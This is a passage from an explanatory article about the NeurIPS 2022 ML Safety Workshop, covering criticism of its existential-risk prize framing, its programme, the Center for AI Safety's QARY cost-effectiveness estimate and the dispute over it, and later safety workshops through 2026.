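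A second objection is that a focus on existential risk may exclude other safety work. Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh raise this objection in general terms in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed safety research. They worry that tying AI safety to existential risk could put off researchers who approach it differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the existential arguments resist safety measures. They found plenty of work on practical problems with current systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability.

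The workshop invited safety research that did not mention extinction, and half the prize money was open to it. AE Studio's winning paper was about people misusing language models that were already on the market. Researchers who disliked the existential framing could therefore submit, present and win, but they were eligible for only half the money and could see that the organizers would pay extra for papers that discussed extinction.

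Researchers on fairness and privacy had a stronger complaint, but its cause was the choice of four areas rather than the prize. The NeurIPS schedule for 9 December also lists a workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, which covered security, privacy, fairness and ethics. Having that alternative meant the exclusion did less harm to individual authors, but the two groups spent the day in separate online rooms, which is close to the division that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to avoid.

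The objection about framing seems more serious than the one about exclusion. The organizers could have addressed exclusion by widening the call, but judges have to assess an analysis by its reasoning when nobody can measure the outcome. Publishing the winning analyses with the judges' reasons would have let outsiders see whether the prize money had produced careful thought.

### The day's programme

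The workshop combined invited talks, a live panel and two poster sessions, which NeurIPS lists separately as *Morning Poster Session* (2022) and *Afternoon Poster Session* (2022). With over a hundred accepted papers, a single session would have been crowded even online. Two sessions also suited people in different time zones. The workshop ran from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m. in California, 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. in London, and 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Beijing.

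Some participants had to divide their time between workshops. The Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop, where the Go researchers also had a poster, overlapped with the ML Safety Workshop for more than five hours. The workshop on trustworthy machine learning overlapped with the ML Safety Workshop's whole programme.

NeurIPS lists the panel as a discussion with the invited speakers, and its recording names Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, though other people may have given talks without joining the panel. Bo Li, of the University of Illinois, studied attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them, and also helped organize the trustworthy machine learning workshop that day. Sharon Li, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was known for methods of detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. Sadigh, a Stanford roboticist, worked on robots that learn people's preferences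 from their choices and corrections. These specialties match robustness, monitoring and alignment fairly well, but none of the panelists was known mainly for systemic safety.

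## What the workshop cost and what it is estimated to have achieved

The Center for AI Safety later tried to measure the workshop's value against its cost. Its analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (11 July 2023), also covers two other programs at NeurIPS 2022, the ML Safety Social and the Trojan Detection Challenge. The Center commissioned the models and Hendrycks advised on them, so the Center was assessing its own work. The analysis describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses", most of them made after "a short moment of thought".

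### The modeled budget

The study puts the workshop's budget at about $110,000. Prizes account for $100,000, fixed costs such as planning for about $6,200, and the event itself for about $520. The remaining $3,500 or so is for labor that grows with the number of entries, such as judging.

These figures are inputs to a model, not audited accounts. The estimates treat each program as if it had not happened yet, so the $110,000 is a target and doesn't show whether the organizers paid out all the prize money. It also leaves out most of the volunteers' time. If each of the hundred or so accepted papers got the three reviews that the NeurIPS chairs recommended, $3,500 would come to less than $12 a review.

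### The quality-adjusted research year

The study measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The work has to happen now, and the scientist has to stay in AI. The model converts other people's work into this unit by multiplying seven factors and adding up the result over 60 years:

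QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt

Here t is the number of years since the program, and the factors are:

- s, scientist-equivalence: how much an hour of this kind of researcher's work is worth compared with a scientist's. A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. PhD students rise to about 0.67 on average after graduating, because some become scientists or professors.
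- a, ability: 1 for an average machine-learning researcher. The authors used 1 for everyone at the workshop.
- h, research labor: the share of a full working year spent on research.
- r, relevance: 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for Trojans, 100 for "power aversion" (keeping AI systems from seeking power) and 0 for topics that the Center thinks have little to do with safety.
- p, productivity: output compared with the researcher's peak.
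- d, time discount: research done a year from now counts 20% less than research done today, and so on for each further year.
- q, the probability that the person is still working in AI.

A program's benefit is the expected QARYs with it minus the expected QARYs without it, so work that participants would have done anyway does not count.

In the paper's simple example of the calculation, a program costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers, who would otherwise spend their whole careers on topics with a relevance of 0. The program gives each of them a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness for the next 60 years instead. All the other factors are 1. The program therefore produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per researcher, or 60 QARYs in total, which is 600 per $1 million.

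### How the estimate reached 360

The estimate for the workshop starts from the same gain of 0.6 QARYs per person. With the workshop's own cost and number of participants, the total is 340 QARYs, which implies about 570 participants. These include everyone who submitted a paper and anyone else who watched at least one complete presentation. The attendance figures are described as very rough.

Adjusting for seniority then raised the total to 710, because professors made up a large share of the participants and each professor counts as ten scientists or a hundred current PhD students in the model.

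The largest increase, to 5,200, came from replacing the example's 1% chance with the Center's own guess about how the workshop changed people's research. The assumed change is small, about 0.05 to 0.1 on the relevance scale across the three programs, and the jump from 710 to 5,200 implies roughly 0.07 for the workshop. The study attributes part of the change among authors to the prizes for existential-risk analyses, but it does not assume that their workshop papers were much more relevant than what they would have written anyway.

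Finally, the total fell to 360 after adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount. The discount accounts for most of this roughly fourteenfold fall. At 20% a year, 60 years of steady research count as only about 4.5 years, a thirteenfold reduction.

The discount is based on how research fields grow. A researcher can shape a field of three people far more than a field of 300, and the analysis includes a guess that mechanistic interpretability would have had 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. The analysis also mentions the opposite view, that the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models. Under that view, the workshop's total would be much larger, though the three NeurIPS programs would keep the same order.

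The discount also makes the estimate easier to check. If the workshop changed people's research by a steady amount, about half of the discounted benefit should have arrived within just over three years, by early 2026. Much of the predicted work should therefore already be in participants' publication records.

### How the workshop compares with other programs

The study compares the three NeurIPS programs with two imaginary variants and with paying researchers directly to work on Trojans.

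| Program | Modeled cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
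| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures the workshop was about 19 times as cost-effective as funding a scientist, mainly because it cost about $200 per participant, compared with $500,000 for the scientist. Other assumptions favor the scientist, who is modeled as having ten times the average ability and switching completely from an irrelevant topic to Trojans. But the benefit of funding the scientist ends after a year, while the workshop's small effect continues for decades.

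The social was even more cost-effective because it cost so little and, like the workshop, attracted many professors. A reader who ran the study's code got an estimate of about 0.5 QARYs per attendee for the social, and thought this surprisingly high for a social event. The workshop's figure was about 0.6. The same reader noticed that one step in the social's calculation seemed to assume 400 attendees when the model's average was about 312, and suspected an error. Even if the social's figure is right, the Center could not have expected twenty times the benefit from spending $110,000 on one social, and the authors say that socials scale poorly.

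The Trojan challenge scored far lower, partly because many entrants were engineers, whom the model gives little weight and assumes did not change their research afterwards. The hypothetical power aversion prize is the same as the challenge except that it has $15,000 less in awards and a topic the Center rates as ten times more relevant. Its estimated benefit is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the challenge. The Center's own relevance ratings can therefore affect the results more than almost anything else in the model. The Center acknowledges this and says that two plausible views of relevance could lead to results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

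### What the extra prize money added

The cheaper workshop, which is the same event with $75,000 less in awards, is the most useful comparison for judging the $100,000 in prizes. In the model, it produces 250 QARYs, 110 fewer than the full workshop. The extra $75,000 therefore buys about 1,470 QARYs per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average of 3,300 but well above the 170 for funding a scientist.

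In the model, prize money works by attracting more entrants. Each new entrant lowers everyone else's expected winnings, so people stop entering once the expected award is too small to attract more. Every extra dollar therefore brings in fewer people than the one before. The authors set the strength of this effect "very informally", using survey answers about the actual budget and their own intuition about other budgets. They advise skepticism about estimates for any budget other than the real one, so the figure of 1,470 is less reliable than 3,300.

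The subtraction also can't show which prizes the organizers should have cut, because the model combines both pools of awards into one sum. If writing an analysis changed an author's later research and winning a best-paper award did not, $25,000 spent entirely on analyses might have kept more of the benefit than the model suggests.

### The dispute over the assumed shifts

When the authors posted the study on online forums, a commenter objected that the results for the workshop and the social depended heavily on how many researchers each event had "converted" to more relevant topics, and could not find an explanation of those numbers. The study explains them only in a footnote. The authors say there that they asked people with direct experience of the programs what participants worked on and how each program might have changed that, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They call this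 "not a robust method".

The authors replied that they had weighted these answers by the Center's relevance ratings. For the workshop, they started from about 107 submitted papers with separate sets of authors. (This is close to the number of accepted papers, so they may have counted only those.) The people they asked expected that, without the workshop, about 3% of the papers would have been on topics rated 100, 30% on topics rated 10, another 30% on topics rated 1, and most of the rest on topics rated 0.1. These shares give an average rating of about 6.3, but the authors reported 3.41 and did not explain the difference. The discrepancy may not affect the result much, because the benefit depends on the change in relevance, not on its starting level.

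Little evidence supports the change itself. The people interviewed expected the workshop to produce 0.05 papers rated 100, 0.25 rated 10, one rated 2, four rated 1 and one rated 0.5. They thought the papers in the top two groups would not otherwise have existed, and that each of the others had a 30% chance of being due to the workshop. Weighted by relevance and by these chances, the expected papers add up to about 9.5 points, 5 of which come from the equivalent of a one-in-twenty chance of a single paper rated 100. Spread over 107 papers, the total is a rise of about 0.09 per paper, which is within the range the study assumes for participants' later research. The reply does not show how that range was derived from the interviewees' estimates.

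The authors conceded that the process was far from perfect but argued that the ranking of the programs did not depend much on conversions. The assumed effects on relevance differed between programs by a factor of only about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and average seniority by about seven.

The commenter answered that this holds only if any error is similar for every program. If workshops converted a hundred times as many people as socials, or the reverse, the ranking would change, and nothing in the study rules that out. The commenter thought that numbers like these could help an organization turn its intuitions into decisions, but that outsiders could learn little from them beyond what those intuitions were.

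The commenter has the stronger argument. The factor of two comes from the same interviews the commenter questions, so it can't show that those interviews were accurate. The ranking is more reliable where costs differ enormously, as they do between the workshop and a $500,000 salary. Even then, the workshop would no longer rank higher if its effect on research were about a twentieth of the assumed size, and a guess about such a small effect could easily be wrong by that much.

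### What better evidence would look like

The authors themselves recommend comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group, and in their reply they said they would also want to survey participants at both points. A survey beforehand would record what people were already planning, which they may misremember after attending a safety workshop. Publication records would show whether their work changed.

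The choice of comparison group matters especially for this workshop because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the workshop, and interest in AI safety grew quickly over the following months. Many participants would probably have moved toward safety topics in 2023 anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison would include all of that movement in the workshop's estimated effect. Participants might instead be compared with authors from another NeurIPS workshop on a nearby subject, or with authors whose papers the organizers narrowly rejected. Neither group is perfect, since people who chose a workshop with prizes for existential-risk analyses may already have been more interested in the subject.

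It is too late to run the survey that should have been done beforehand, but the publication records still exist. The bigger difficulty is that the estimated effect is small. A change of 0.09 from a starting average of 3.41 is under 3%, and with about a hundred papers, ordinary changes of topic could hide it. A null result would rule out a large effect on participants but would not disprove the Center's estimate.

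### What the Center did next

There is no sign that the Center for AI Safety held a second workshop, and it now lists the workshop as a past project. *AISN #28* (2023), the center's review of its work that year, describes socials at NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), each with roughly 300 researchers, but no new ML Safety Workshop. It also describes another Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS, this time with a track on attacking large language models, which drew over 125 teams.

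Replacing a $110,000 workshop with two socials fits the study's results, but repeating the Trojan competition doesn't, because it had the lowest score of the three NeurIPS programs. According to the study, its models should support decisions rather than determine them, and the Center may have valued the competition for the detection methods it produced, which QARYs don't measure directly.

The Center also began offering support that a conference workshop can't. In February 2023 it opened a computing cluster that safety researchers could use for free. By November about 200 people were using it on 63 projects, and they had produced 32 papers. The Center surveyed the research groups, and 70% of those that answered said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster. People who receive free computing have a reason to answer generously, but the survey did at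 least collect the researchers' own judgments of what would have happened without it. The Center's active projects now include the cluster, a textbook, courses and SafeBench, a $250,000 competition for ways of measuring AI risks.

### Later workshops on the same subjects

Other organizers now run many workshops on some of the topics in the 2022 call. The closest match in 2026 is probably ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, held in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April, which accepted 144 papers. Its call covered adversarial attacks, distribution shift, monitoring of models in use, interpretability and alignment, but had no equivalent of systemic safety and did not mention existential risk.

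Trustworthy AI for Good, an ICML workshop that summer, came closer to systemic safety. It invited papers on robustness, alignment and monitoring after deployment, and also aimed to protect democratic institutions. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) also lists separate events on mechanistic interpretability, technical AI governance and failures of AI agents. Another ICML workshop, *Pluralistic Alignment*, dealt with aligning AI to values that differ between people, a question the 2021 agenda had largely left aside.

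The 2025 workshops were similarly specialized. NeurIPS's *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data* covered adversarial robustness and distribution shift, and another NeurIPS workshop covered the fairness, transparency and safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. An ICML workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models mentioned progress toward superintelligence. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI also held the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* for over 300 people just before NeurIPS.

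NeurIPS 2026 takes place on three continents, with workshops from 11 to 13 December. Its program (NeurIPS, 2026) includes events on the safety and security of AI agents, the security of language models, interpretability and trustworthy evaluation, but none has the same name as the 2022 workshop.

There is no good evidence that the 2022 workshop contributed to this growth. Workshops of every kind have multiplied. NeurIPS received 106 proposals in 2022, 204 in 2024 (Salim, Han et al., *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, 2024), and 454 valid ones in 2026. At ICML, proposals rose from about 150 to 247 in a single year, and at least 60 of the 2026 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title. Companies were also releasing more capable models and agents, which gave researchers reasons to propose safety workshops even if they had never heard of this one.

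The organizers of later events don't provide an obvious link to the 2022 workshop either. None of the eight people who ran the 2026 ICLR workshop had organized the 2022 one. The organizers of *Safe Generative AI*, held at NeurIPS in 2024, justified it by claiming that no workshop had focused on its topic for two years. Their claim left out ICML's workshop on the next generation of AI safety, held less than five months earlier, which suggests that organizers in this area did not always know about each other's events.
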